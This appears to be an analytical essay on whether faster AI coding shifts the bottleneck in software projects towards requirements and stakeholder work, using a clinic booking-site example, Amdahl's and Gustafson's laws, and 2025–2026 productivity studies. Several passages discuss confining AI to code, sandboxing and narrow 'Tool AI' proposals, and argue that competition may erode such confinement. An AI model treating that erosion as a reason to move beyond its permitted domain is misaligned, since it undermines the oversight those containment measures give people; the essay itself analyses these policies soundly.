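# Whether automating routine coding pushes AI into requirements and stakeholder work

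## What does the argument claim?

Developing software involves finding out what a program is for, writing it, and checking whether it helped. In the 2020s, language models took over a growing share of the writing. Early tools completed a line or a function at a time. Later tools, called coding agents, write, run and revise code over many steps with little supervision. Many writers on software now think that code is no longer the scarce part of the job. The bottleneck argument goes further and claims that nobody can keep AI to writing code, because firms will also use it for the part that is scarce.

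### A clinic wants online booking

The phone line at a clinic with six doctors and two receptionists might jam at eight every morning, so the manager asks a small software firm for a website where patients can book their own appointments. A coding agent could build a site from that one request in an afternoon, but it probably wouldn't be the site the clinic needs.

The receptionists hold back about a third of each day's appointments for people who fall ill overnight, though nobody has written this down. They also give a double appointment to any patient who needs an interpreter. Someone from the software firm learns these things by sitting at the front desk for a morning and asking. Software engineers call this requirements elicitation, which means finding out what people need, including needs they have not mentioned or do not yet know they have.

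The people at the clinic, however, want different things. The manager would like every slot online, because empty slots cost money. The doctors want to keep control of their diaries, and the receptionists want to keep holding slots back. Patients who don't use the web will lose out if everyone else has taken the week's appointments by midnight. A privacy regulator has views on what the site may ask about the reason for a visit. All of these are stakeholders, meaning anyone with a claim on what a system does. Programming skill can't settle how many slots should go online. Somebody has to get the stakeholders to agree on a number. Suppose they choose 60 percent, released two weeks ahead.

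Now the firm can write a specification and design the system. It has to decide, for example, what happens to thirty bookings when a doctor calls in sick, or what happens if two patients press the button in the same second. Next comes the code for the database, the web pages, the text-message reminders and the link to the clinic's old records system, along with the tests that compare all this with the specification.

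Three months after the site goes live, the phones are quiet at eight, but missed appointments have risen from 5 percent to 9 percent. The program has no bug, but patients have been booking two or three slots in case one suits them and forgetting the others. Somebody has to notice the increase, find the cause, weigh it against the quieter phones and decide whether to limit each patient to one open booking, which means asking the clinic again.

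Stakeholder work means eliciting needs, negotiating trade-offs and judging the results of deployment, while coding means writing and testing the code. Design is neither, because it involves more than writing code, but a designer can do most of it without stakeholders present.

### The five premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. AI removes most of the accidental effort in coding, meaning the work that comes from tools and methods and that better tools can take away.
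2. The limit on productivity then lies in the steps that remain.
3. Those steps are mainly stakeholder work, and they hold most of the commercial value.
4. Competition leads firms to give that work to AI agents.
5. Doing the work well requires outcome-steering: choosing actions by their predicted effects on the world, and adjusting them as results come in.

Conclusion: nobody can confine AI to code.

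The argument makes three separate claims. It says that the bottleneck moves (premises 1 to 3), that AI follows it (premise 4), and that confinement must fail. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two, and most of the software engineers who write about this do something close to that.

### What Brooks meant by "essential"

The first premise takes its terms from *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986), in which Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, tried to explain why no single invention would make software development ten times as productive within a decade. He borrowed a distinction from Aristotle between essential difficulties, which are inherent in the nature of software, and accidental difficulties, which currently accompany its production but are not inherent in it. Slow machines and awkward programming languages are accidental difficulties,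 and Brooks thought that most of the big past gains in productivity had come from removing such obstacles. Most observers estimated that high-level languages, which free the programmer from thinking about bits and registers, had multiplied productivity at least fivefold.

Brooks describes the essence of a program as a set of interlocking concepts: data, the relations among data items, and algorithms. He argues that the hard part of building software is "the specification, design, and testing of this conceptual construct", and that expressing it in a programming language is much easier. For the clinic, the construct is the rules for which slots open when, how a booking links a doctor, a room and a patient, and what happens when one of them drops out. These rules stay the same whatever the programming language, and whether a person or a model writes the code.

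Some of the work Brooks called essential does not involve stakeholders. He named four properties that make this work hard: complexity, conformity, changeability and invisibility. Conformity and changeability come from people and institutions. The booking site has to fit a records system that other people designed for their own reasons, and it has to change whenever the clinic's users or the law change. Complexity comes from the enormous number of states a program can be in and from the interactions between its parts. Invisibility means that software has no floor plan or scale model on which a designer could spot a contradiction. A designer can work on complexity and invisibility alone. If AI removed all the accidental effort, much of the remaining work would still be technical, and a capable enough agent might do it without hearing from a patient.

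Testing divides in the same way. Checking that two patients can never get the same slot compares the program with its specification. Asking whether a two-week booking window was a sensible rule tests the specification itself. Brooks thought that debugging the specification was much of the essence of programming.

Some of the argument's best material comes from Brooks, who thought the hardest single part of building software was deciding precisely what to build, because "the client does not know what he wants" and has rarely thought about the problem in enough detail. He even said that a client cannot fully specify a modern program before trying some versions of it. He proposed building rough prototypes quickly and letting the client react to them.

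That remedy complicates the bottleneck argument a little. If code takes little effort to produce, so do prototypes, and the clinic could try four booking sites in a week where it used to argue about one on paper. An AI system that only wrote code would then ease the requirements bottleneck as well as expose it. Brooks did not foresee this. The AI he knew was speech recognition, image recognition and rule-based expert systems, and he expected little from any aid to expression because he thought the difficulty lay in "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

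### Who holds which premise

The first premise is the least disputed. *The Specification Paradox* (Sirqueira and Faciroli, 2026) applies Brooks's distinction between accidental and essential complexity to language models, which it says reduce accidental complexity by automating implementation but leave essential complexity unchanged. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (De La Cruz, 2026) lists the friction that generative AI reduces, including boilerplate code, translation between programming languages, test scaffolding and local debugging. The remaining burdens include understanding what stakeholders intend, architectural trade-offs, security and long-term maintenance. Both papers say that AI removes "some" of the effort, while the premise is that it removes "most", though the difference shrinks as coding agents improve.

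Sean Grove, who works on alignment research at OpenAI, gives the bluntest statement of the second premise in his conference talk *The New Code* (2025). He told an audience of engineers that structured communication is the bottleneck, and that they would feel this more starkly as models advanced. His reasoning follows Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps the whole only in proportion to that part's share of the time. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (Alenezi, 2026) reviews the recent literature and places the new constraint in stating intent, controlling the architecture and verifying the result. Of these, only the first clearly requires talking to stakeholders.

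*Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) tested AI agents on building whole programs and examined why they failed. Most failures came from requirements that the agents left out or misread while planning, and 3.2 percent came from technical problems beyond the agents' ability. These results give some support to the second premise but less to the third. An agent that skips a requirement has misread what somebody asked for. Getting a receptionist to mention the slots she holds back is a different skill, which an agent could lack even if it handled stated requirements well.

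The third premise relies heavily on Grove, who estimated, without measurements, that code is 10 to 20 percent of the value an engineer brings and structured communication is the other 80 to 90 percent. His list of communication runs from talking to users, through planning and sharing plans with colleagues, to checking whether the code had the intended effect on users' lives. The first and last of these are stakeholder work, but much of what lies between is engineers talking to engineers, and the list even includes translating the plan into code. The value an engineer brings is also not quite the same as commercial value, which depends on what customers will pay for. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has made a related claim about product management, the job of deciding what a software team should build. The safest reading is that the valuable work left over includes stakeholder work, since an estimate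 given in a talk is not enough evidence that it is mainly stakeholder work.

The fourth premise changes who does the work. Nearly all the people who say that specification and judgment are becoming more valuable expect humans to supply them. Sirqueira and Faciroli's central thesis is that the better AI gets at generating software, the more depends on specifications that people produce. They hold that language models do not independently negotiate requirements or resolve conflicts between stakeholders. De La Cruz expects "bounded autonomy", with agents working inside controls that engineers design. Alenezi leaves intent, judgment and accountability with the engineer. Even Grove describes the most valuable programmer as the person who communicates best, though he also imagines a tool that would point out ambiguities while someone writes a specification, which is a first step towards involving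 AI in elicitation.

Support for the fourth premise comes from writing about AI agents in general. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, contrasts AI that only advises (a tool) with AI that acts (an agent). It claims that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, which makes a world of tools unstable. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are building agents because users and investors want them. Neither piece discusses requirements or stakeholders. Applying them to the fourth premise means assuming that what holds for agents in general also holds for the analyst at the clinic's front desk, and the software engineers just quoted deny that, at least for now.

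The fifth premise comes from another part of that supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, which divides the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards some outcomes over others. The chess program Stockfish steers by picking moves that lead towards checkmate, whatever its opponent tries. According to the supplement, any mind that does a nontrivial task very effectively does both, even when the task looks like pure prediction. For example, a physicist who wants good predictions has to plan experiments, and may find halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets.

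If the clinic told an agent to bring missed appointments back to 5 percent, the agent might send reminders, watch the rate, move the reminders to the evening, and then try a limit on open bookings. This is outcome-steering, because the agent chooses actions by their effects on the clinic's results. An agent that writes code to send a reminder 24 hours before each appointment, because the specification requires it, is not steering those results. It may still be steering outcomes inside the codebase, since a coding agent that runs its tests and revises until they pass is also choosing actions by their effects. If every nontrivial task involves steering, then coding does too, and the fifth premise cannot rest on that general claim alone. It requires the narrower claim that stakeholder work calls for steering *people and institutions*, and the supplement contains no argument for that claim.

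None of these writers combines all five premises. The first three come from software engineering and the last two from the debate about AI agents. The argument most needs support for the link between these two groups.

### Why the conclusion matters

Confinement to code is a policy under which an AI system writes and tests software, and people handle all dealings with the outside world. At the clinic, the agent would get a written specification and made-up patient records. It would never talk to a receptionist, and it would learn about the missed appointments only if a person included them in a new specification.

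Some proposals for safer AI depend on similar restrictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, suggests that people might operate an AI agent safely if they keep its abilities narrow, for example by training it on limited data for one task. They could also restrict its actions to its own domain, such as driving a car or running a drug-discovery robot. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this would not remove all the risk, since narrow systems might still collude. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues for "Tool AI" that does not combine high autonomy, generality and capability in one system. He considers capable but narrow and very controllable systems, such as the Go program AlphaGo, among the least problematic.

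*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) also treats limits on a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence as a current research priority. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document. One method it describes is sandboxing, which restricts the ways an agent can directly affect the world.

Programming is an obvious candidate for the domain to which these proposals would confine AI, although they do not single it out. Code is valuable, and a machine can test much of it without consulting anyone. But if the bottleneck argument is right, AI will not stay confined even to programming, because the more successful it is at coding, the more money there is in letting it work outside that domain.

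The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. Competition and the need for steering would show that confinement is expensive, and perhaps that it gets more expensive as code gets cheaper, but not that firms cannot maintain it. Firms often accept expensive restrictions when a law, an insurer or a large customer requires them. The clinic, for example, may not let its receptionists prescribe drugs, however long the queue.

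## How much can faster coding speed up a software project?

The second premise of the bottleneck argument is that productivity comes to depend on whatever steps remain. It starts from arithmetic that the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out for hardware in 1967. Engineers wanted to run programs faster by dividing the work among many processors, but some instructions have to run one after another, and extra processors don't speed those up. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), Amdahl put them at about 40 percent of the instructions in real programs. He thought engineers might halve that share but would probably never cut it by two-thirds, and he concluded that parallel machines would reach at most five to seven times the speed of one processor.

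### Amdahl's law in a 100-hour project

The general rule is:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and the speedup is the old total time divided by the new one. The term 1 − p is the share spent on everything else, which doesn't change. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches its upper limit, 1/(1 − p).

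Suppose the clinic's booking site would take 100 hours to build without AI. An agent then makes coding ten times as fast, and another tool later does the same for review and testing.

| Step | Hours without AI | Coding 10 times faster | Review and testing 10 times faster too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Requirements and negotiation | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Review and testing | 25 | 25 | 2.5 |
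| Release and follow-up | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 41.5 |
| Speedup | 1 | 1.56 | 2.41 |
| Requirements as a share of the total | 20% | 31% | 48% |

Tenfold faster coding makes the project 1.56 times as fast. Instant coding would make it only 1.67 times as fast, so the firm already has most of the speedup it can get from faster coding. Requirements work takes the same amount of time as before, so it becomes a larger share of the project.

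Once coding takes 4 hours, doubling its speed again saves 2 hours, while doubling the speed of the 20 hours of requirements work saves 10. If the firm kept people doing requirements work at the old pace, the project would still take at least 20 hours, however good the other tools became.

In this project, though, requirements are not the first place to look. Review and testing is the largest step once coding gets faster, at 25 of the 64 hours, and requirements overtake it only when review speeds up as well. The arithmetic moves the bottleneck somewhere else, but where it goes depends on the hours at the start. (Some of the last 15 hours, such as those spent on the missed appointments, are stakeholder work too.)

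Brooks asked how much of the effort would have to be accidental for its complete removal to bring a tenfold gain. If p is the accidental share, setting 1/(1 − p) equal to 10 gives p = 0.9, so the gain could exceed tenfold only if accidental effort were more than nine-tenths of the total. He doubted that it was, because he believed, without offering measurements, that conceptual work already took most of the time. By the same formula, if high-level languages multiplied productivity by five, as he reported, they removed about four-fifths of the work programmers did before, which left much less for later tools to remove.

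### How much of the work is coding?

The 40 hours of coding are invented, and published estimates of the real share range from about 11 percent to more than 60 percent.

A well-documented low estimate of how much time developers spend coding comes from just before coding agents arrived. In June and July 2024, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, asked 6,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers in India and the United States how they had spent their last five working days. The 484 who gave complete answers spent about 11 percent of that time on coding, 9 percent on debugging and 12 percent on communication and meetings. Only 8 percent of those invited responded, and all worked at Microsoft, which was in the middle of a security push. *The AI-Native Developer* (Choudhuri, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2026) gives 14 percent for writing code and 13 percent for meetings, apparently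 from the same survey. The figures probably differ because one paper reports medians and the other means.

Other sources also give low figures when they define coding narrowly. Atlassian, which sells software to developers, reports 16 percent. In *EngThrive*, a paper on how Microsoft measures engineering productivity, Houck, Bozarth and colleagues (2026) put new code at about 15 percent of the day, or 25 to 30 percent with testing and debugging. They warn managers not to expect 50 percent more innovation when they hear that AI cuts the time for some coding tasks by 56 percent. Even if that saving applied to all new code, it would shorten the developer's day by only about 8 percent. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares several time-use studies and finds 11 to 16 percent under narrow definitions, but over 60 percent when coding includes neighbouring activities such as debugging and refactoring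 (reorganising code without changing what it does).

In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers estimated that they spent 29 percent of a regular week writing code, 17 percent in meetings, 14 percent debugging and 10 percent running tests. A December 2025 Stack Overflow poll, *Tell us what you really really do not want to spend time working on*, also found that developers spend most of their time writing code. These more recent results are weak evidence that the share of time spent coding rose after agents arrived, because their samples and lists of activities differ so much from Microsoft's.

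What counts as coding makes a large difference to the ceiling:

| Source and definition | Share of time | Speedup if that share took no time |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues: coding | 11% | 1.12 |
| Atlassian: coding | 16% | 1.19 |
| Houck and colleagues: new code, testing and debugging | 25–30% | 1.33–1.43 |
| *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*: writing code, debugging and running tests | 53% | 2.1 |
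| *Knowledge Activation*: coding in the broad sense | over 60% | over 2.5 |

The popular version of the argument uses a figure near the low end. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly puts coding at about 20 percent of a developer's job and concludes that perfect code generation would bring only a 20 percent speedup, though removing a fifth of the time makes the work 25 percent faster. The article recommends applying AI to the other 80 percent, but its examples, taken from a talk by Angie Jones, are documentation, pull requests and the automated pipeline that builds and tests code. None of these requires much contact with stakeholders, so even a very low coding share doesn't show that stakeholder work takes up the rest of a developer's time.

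### Why developers' hours are the wrong total

Kumar and colleagues gave developers sixteen activities to choose from, including system design, documentation, customer support tickets and task management, but not requirements. A developer who spent a morning gathering requirements at the clinic's front desk would probably have recorded it under communication and meetings, the same category as internal status updates.

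The survey also went only to individual developers, so it left out product managers, who often do much of the requirements work. In a team of five developers and one product manager who all work the same hours, the product manager accounts for 17 percent of the team's time. A survey of only the developers would miss that time and so overstate coding's share of the team's work.

An estimate for the whole process would be more useful, but the available one is second-hand. A blog post, *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which writing and testing code make up 25 to 35 percent of the software lifecycle. Removing all of that work would make a project 1.33 to 1.54 times as fast, a bit below the ceiling in the invented example.

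Hours of work can also differ greatly from calendar time. A one-hour meeting with all six doctors might take three weeks to arrange. Houck and colleagues prefer to measure the time from when a team starts planning a feature to when customers have it. If the booking site takes ten weeks from start to finish and coding takes only one of them, an agent that codes instantly would shorten the project to nine weeks.

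### What coding agents add

Amdahl's formula leaves out any new work that the faster method creates. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) labelled screen recordings of developers working on 74 tasks, some with AI and some without. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the system and reviewing its output. Agents have improved greatly since then, but somebody usually still has to instruct them and check the result. If making coding ten times faster added 10 hours of prompting, waiting and reviewing, the clinic's project would take 74 hours instead of 64, and the speedup would fall from 1.56 to 1.35.

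Surveys from 2026 had similar results. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed a group of professional engineers twice. In the second survey, 82 percent said they spent less time writing code when they used an assistant. Reviewing code was the only one of the six activities in the questionnaire that took more time on average, and the increase was slight. This list also did not include requirements.

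People also still write a good deal of code themselves. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), more than 15,000 developers estimated that, on average, agents had fully written about 47 percent of their code in the previous month. Only about 22 percent of developers left more than 80 percent of their code to agents. If agents write half the code instantly and people write the other half at their old speed, coding gets only twice as fast, and the clinic's project takes 80 hours.

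Developers' own estimates of the time AI saves them are modest. ShiftMag's *This CTO Says 93% of Developers Use AI* reports on a survey of 121,000 developers by DX, a company that measures developer productivity. In the three months to February 2026, respondents said they saved about 4 hours a week, a tenth of a 40-hour week and roughly the same as in mid-2025. If coding takes only 14 percent of the week, or 5.6 hours, there is not much left to save. If the broad definitions are closer to the truth, developers could save much more, and the lack of growth needs another explanation, such as the time spent checking output.

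### When code and people need each other

Amdahl's law describes how long a given job takes. Economists instead ask how much more a team can produce if one input becomes abundant while another stays scarce. They usually model this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, in which the elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a lot of one adds little output without more of the other.

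With equal weights on code (C) and human effort in the remaining steps (H), output is:

Y = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates σ at 0.25 from developers' activity on GitHub, which makes ρ equal to −3. If C and H both start at 1, output also starts at 1, and doubling the amount of code raises it by 21 percent. As code becomes unlimited, C^ρ goes to zero and output approaches (½)^(−1/3), or about 1.26, a gain of only about 26 percent. Most of that gain comes from the first doubling.

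The ceiling depends heavily on both the weight on code and the elasticity. It rises to 59 percent with three-quarters of the weight on code, and to 100 percent with equal weights but an elasticity of 0.5. At an elasticity of 1 or more there is no ceiling, because abundant code can make up for scarce human effort.

The 26 percent gain is smaller than the doubling Amdahl's law allows when coding takes half the time, because the estimate holds human effort fixed. For example, a programmer and an analyst might each do half the work on every website. If the programmer can code instantly but cannot interview anyone, the pair still finish no more websites than the analyst can specify. If the programmer learns to interview and shares that work equally, they finish twice as many. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that fixed effort is a significant simplification, since developers would shift their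 time in practice. The 26 percent therefore applies best to a firm where people can't easily change roles.

The human effort in Demirer and colleagues' model also differs somewhat from the kind in the bottleneck argument. Their production chain runs from lines of code through pull requests to releases, and people mostly review and combine the output of the previous step. It leaves out the clinic's requirements, which come before any code is written, and the missed appointments, which come after release. They suggest that the same framework could cover design and ideas for new features, but they did not measure those.

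### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, looks at the people who direct AI agents and asks how their effort grows with the size of the task. The model divides a task into E small decisions. An agent can guess the routine ones from what it already knows, but a person has to supply the answer to the novel ones, which make up a fraction ν (the Greek letter nu). Human effort, H, has four parts: specifying what the agent should do, verifying its output, correcting its errors, and decomposing the task into pieces that it can handle. In the model, each part grows in proportion to the number of decisions:

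H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The three c's are the effort each decision takes for verification, correction and decomposition. If the booking site involves 1,000 decisions and the agent can guess 900, somebody has to supply the other 100, and a site twice the size needs 200. Correction adds up because small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time, so a person has to keep checking its work.

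Liang states five assumptions:

1. The decisions are roughly independent, and each takes a limited amount of explaining.
2. Every decision is either novel or routine, and the novel fraction stays constant.
3. Verification takes effort in proportion to the amount of output.
4. The person already knows what they want.
5. The agent does not learn during the task.

The main result follows directly from these assumptions. Liang admits that the linear growth of human effort is "essentially bookkeeping", because four costs proportional to E add up to a total proportional to E. Liang considers it less trivial that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or falls to a constant, with nothing in between. But this also follows from the sum, which stays proportional to E unless all four coefficients are zero. The simulations don't add independent support, because they assume a fixed cost for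 each novel decision, check and error, and so produce a straight line.

The model is more useful for showing how much the slope can change. In two simulations with the same novel fraction, 30 percent, human effort per decision falls from 0.84 units to 0.36 when the agent makes fewer mistakes and catches most of them itself. Liang chose the inputs, so these numbers aren't forecasts, but they show that large savings in human time are possible even with a permanent human bottleneck.

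The fourth assumption is the weakest for stakeholder work, since clients rarely know exactly what they want. Liang argues that this strengthens the case, because people who discover their preferences by reacting to partial results have to stay involved throughout. The model also assumes one person with one set of intentions, so it leaves out the effort of getting the doctors and receptionists to agree. It omits user interviews too, and Liang expects such activities to add to the total.

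The assumptions could also fail in ways that reduce human effort. A single instruction, such as "Follow the rules in the old paper diary", might settle fifty decisions. An agent that learned during the project would need fewer answers towards the end, which Liang considers the most likely way for the model to fail. Later projects also involve fewer new decisions. By the twentieth clinic, an agent with access to the earlier projects might guess that the receptionists hold appointments back.

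### Doing more instead of finishing sooner

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job size. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) objected that people who get a faster machine usually give it a bigger problem. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three scientific programs on 1,024 processors. The sequential share was between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200. They reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 by making the problems larger as they added processors, while loading and starting the program took no longer than before.

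By Gustafson's reasoning, the clinic's team still works 100 hours and spends 40 of them on coding. With agents that are ten times as fast, those 40 hours yield what used to take 400. Together with the other 60 hours, the team does 460 hours' worth of work in 100, a speedup of 4.6. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* uses the same shares and gets 1.6 from Amdahl's formula and 4.6 from Gustafson's. The two formulas are consistent. Their results differ because the 40 percent is coding's share of the time with the old tools in Amdahl's formula and its share with the new tools in Gustafson's. With the old tools, coding would have taken 87 percent of the time on the bigger project, and Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6 for that share.

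The main disagreement is whether the other work still takes 60 hours when the team produces ten times as much code, which depends on what the code is for. A firm that builds booking sites for more clinics has to visit each clinic and settle its arguments, so each site takes 64 hours and the firm completes 1.56 sites in the time one used to take. A firm that uses the extra code to test the existing site more thoroughly or make its pages load faster may hardly need to talk to anyone, and could get much closer to 4.6.

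Developers seem to take on more work. Respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describe much of their use of coding agents as exploration, work in unfamiliar areas, or tasks they would otherwise have put off. *Evolving with AI* (2026) combined a survey with logs from developers' editing software. In the survey, 56.5 percent said they spent less time coding because of AI, but in the logs, the amount AI users typed grew by an average of 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. Scientific American describes studies in which developers who use AI release more software but also work longer hours. None of this shows that the extra output is as valuable as the earlier output, and teams have usually put tasks off because they cared less about them.

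If firms use the saved time for more projects of the same kind, the bottleneck argument gets stronger. Faster coding leaves requirements work at 20 hours in a single project, but that work rises to 31 hours when a team fills its 100 hours with new projects. The firm then needs more people who can do it, faster work from the people it has, or an AI system that can take on some of it.

### Overlapping steps and cheap prototypes

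Amdahl's law adds the steps together as if each had to wait for the one before. In practice, an analyst may still be interviewing receptionists while a programmer builds the parts that nobody disputes. If requirements and coding run fully in parallel, the clinic's project takes 80 hours from start to finish: 40 for coding, 25 for review and 15 for release. Making coding ten times faster reduces this only to 60 hours, because the interviews still take 20. The speedup is 1.33 instead of 1.56, and making coding more than twice as fast saves no further time.

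The formula also assumes that faster coding doesn't change the time requirements take, but Brooks's remedy of rapid prototyping suggests that it can. Suppose the firm shows the clinic several working versions instead of a long document. This adds 2 hours of coding but cuts requirements work from 20 hours to 12. The project then takes 58 hours, a speedup of 1.72, which is above the formula's ceiling of 1.67. Requirements make up 21 percent of the total, almost the same share as before AI.

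Prototypes could also increase requirements work, because each version gives people something new to react to. A manager who sees online booking working may ask for online prescriptions too. If requirements work grew to 30 hours, the project would take 76 hours and requirements would be 39 percent of it. Time-use surveys would have trouble showing whether prototypes more often increase or reduce requirements work, since neither Microsoft's sixteen activities nor the six in the 2026 questionnaires include requirements.

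Prototypes probably help more with finding out what stakeholders need than with the rest of stakeholder work. The doctors and receptionists may see exactly what they disagree about when they look at four versions of the site, but someone still has to get them to agree on 60 percent. Prototypes also won't show that missed appointments go up after three months of real use.

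## Where did the bottleneck go when AI sped up coding?

By Amdahl's law, a team that codes faster will end up waiting on some other step, but which step depends on the team. By 2026, researchers had enough records from working developers to check. They found that work queued just after coding, when people review, merge and release the new code, and that many of the extra programs had hardly any users. None of them measured how long the work before coding takes, though much of the delay should be there if the bottleneck argument is right.

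### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues conducted the largest of these studies, combining public records from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's internal records of who used its Copilot tools. Their data cover more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026, and three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and then submit a pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before merging it.

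People who take up a new tool differ from those who don't, often because they are about to start a big project. To try to account for this, Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a developer who never took up any of the tools and had made a similar number of commits (saved bundles of changes) over eleven weeks. The second developer had to be active on the same date one year earlier, because developers who looked like non-users in 2025 might have been using AI in private. Then, for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, they compared how far each developer in the pair had moved from their own earlier average.

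| Change in weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Docker (not an AI tool) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +183% |
| Files touched | +51% | +187% | +52% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +12% |

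The study's headline figures of about 180 percent more commits, 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases are sums of the three AI columns. The autocomplete column covers people who subscribed in 2022, and the other two cover people who took up agents in 2025, so the sums estimate what a developer would gain from using all three kinds of tool. The total for releases includes only the first two columns because autonomous agents can't publish a release.

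These figures average each developer's percentage gain, so they give small contributors a lot of weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but together they produce only 11 percent more commits. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active.

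The release figure also covers fewer people, because a percentage change can't be calculated for developers who started with no releases. Only about 14,000 of the 121,000 agent adoptions in the commit analysis count towards it. The developers included are probably busier than the rest and would have gained less at every step, so some of the fall from 109 percent to 20 percent may come from comparing different people. The gains also varied widely between tools. Releases rose by 29 percent among Claude Code adopters, but by about 1 percent or less among users of Copilot's interactive agent and of OpenAI's Codex, even though the Codex users wrote 94 percent more commits themselves.

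### What the matching can rule out

The Docker column is a check on the method. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run and has no AI in it. If people tend to adopt tools when they are getting busy, output should also seem to rise when they adopt Docker. It did, sharply in the first weeks, but the gain in commits settled at 23 percent. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, had no clear lasting effect. Even if the whole Docker gain came from people being busy, interactive agents would still have raised commits by about 86 percent.

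The same check is much less reassuring for releases. Developers who adopted Docker worked on projects with 12 percent more releases, which is over half the gain with interactive agents and slightly more than the gain with autocomplete. The agents themselves may have added as little as 8 percentage points. Docker probably helps people release software, and some of its new users in 2025 were probably using AI too, so 8 is a low estimate. A smaller effect on releases would make the drop-off after coding steeper, so this doesn't weaken the main finding.

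Matching on the same date a year earlier removes seasonal patterns such as holidays, but anything else that made GitHub developers busier in 2025 than in 2024 would count as an effect of the tools. The method also depends on public traces. When the researchers checked these against GitHub's internal records for November 2025, they had identified only 24 percent of the people who used Copilot's autonomous agent. The others worked entirely in private, so the data mostly leaves out software that a firm writes for a client like the clinic.

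### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution from the autocomplete column alone. Autocomplete helps only with typing code, so in their model any gain further down the table has to pass through people first. Each step combines the output of the step before with a fixed amount of human effort, in the CES form used for code and human effort above:

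gain at this step = (θ × (gain at the previous step)^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

The gains are expressed as multiples, so 228 percent more lines of code is a gain of 3.28. The weight θ (theta) measures how heavily a step relies on what the previous step produced, and ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, as before. Demirer and colleagues assumed that θ and σ are the same at every step and found that a θ of about 0.75 and a σ of about 0.25 best fit the measured gains.

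With those values, the formula predicts that 228 percent more lines of code will lead to 54 percent more files (51 measured), 30 percent more commits (36 measured), 19 percent more pull requests (11 measured), 13 percent more projects (14 measured) and 9 percent more releases (10 measured). This is a close fit for a formula with two adjustable numbers.

The low elasticity comes largely from the first drop, from 228 percent to 51 percent. When code and human effort are complements, a gain shrinks most at the first step that needs people and then levels off, whereas it shrinks more evenly when they are substitutes. But the column for Docker, which doesn't write any code, has much the same shape, starting with a drop from 183 percent to 68 percent. Perhaps anyone who begins a burst of work changes a lot of lines in relatively few files. Demirer and colleagues call their production function "highly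 stylized" and describe the result as suggestive, which seems right. The elasticity reasonably summarizes the drop-off in the table, but it isn't separate evidence that people cause it.

The fitted model bears on premise 3. It implies that even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only about 9.4 percent, because people would still limit each of the five later steps. But interactive agents raised releases by about 20 percent. Demirer and colleagues argue that agents exceed the model's prediction because they also help with files, commits and pull requests. If so, AI can ease the limits on steps after coding by doing more of the technical work, without any contact with stakeholders.

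Demirer's advice to managers, given in an interview with Eastwood (*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*), is consistent with this. He says some of the bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks", and recommends smaller teams and more people on merging, releasing and maintaining software. He also sees a use for AI in fleshing out prototypes and summarising meetings, which is closer to requirements and stakeholder work, but he doesn't name requirements as the main constraint.

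### More apps, but no more use

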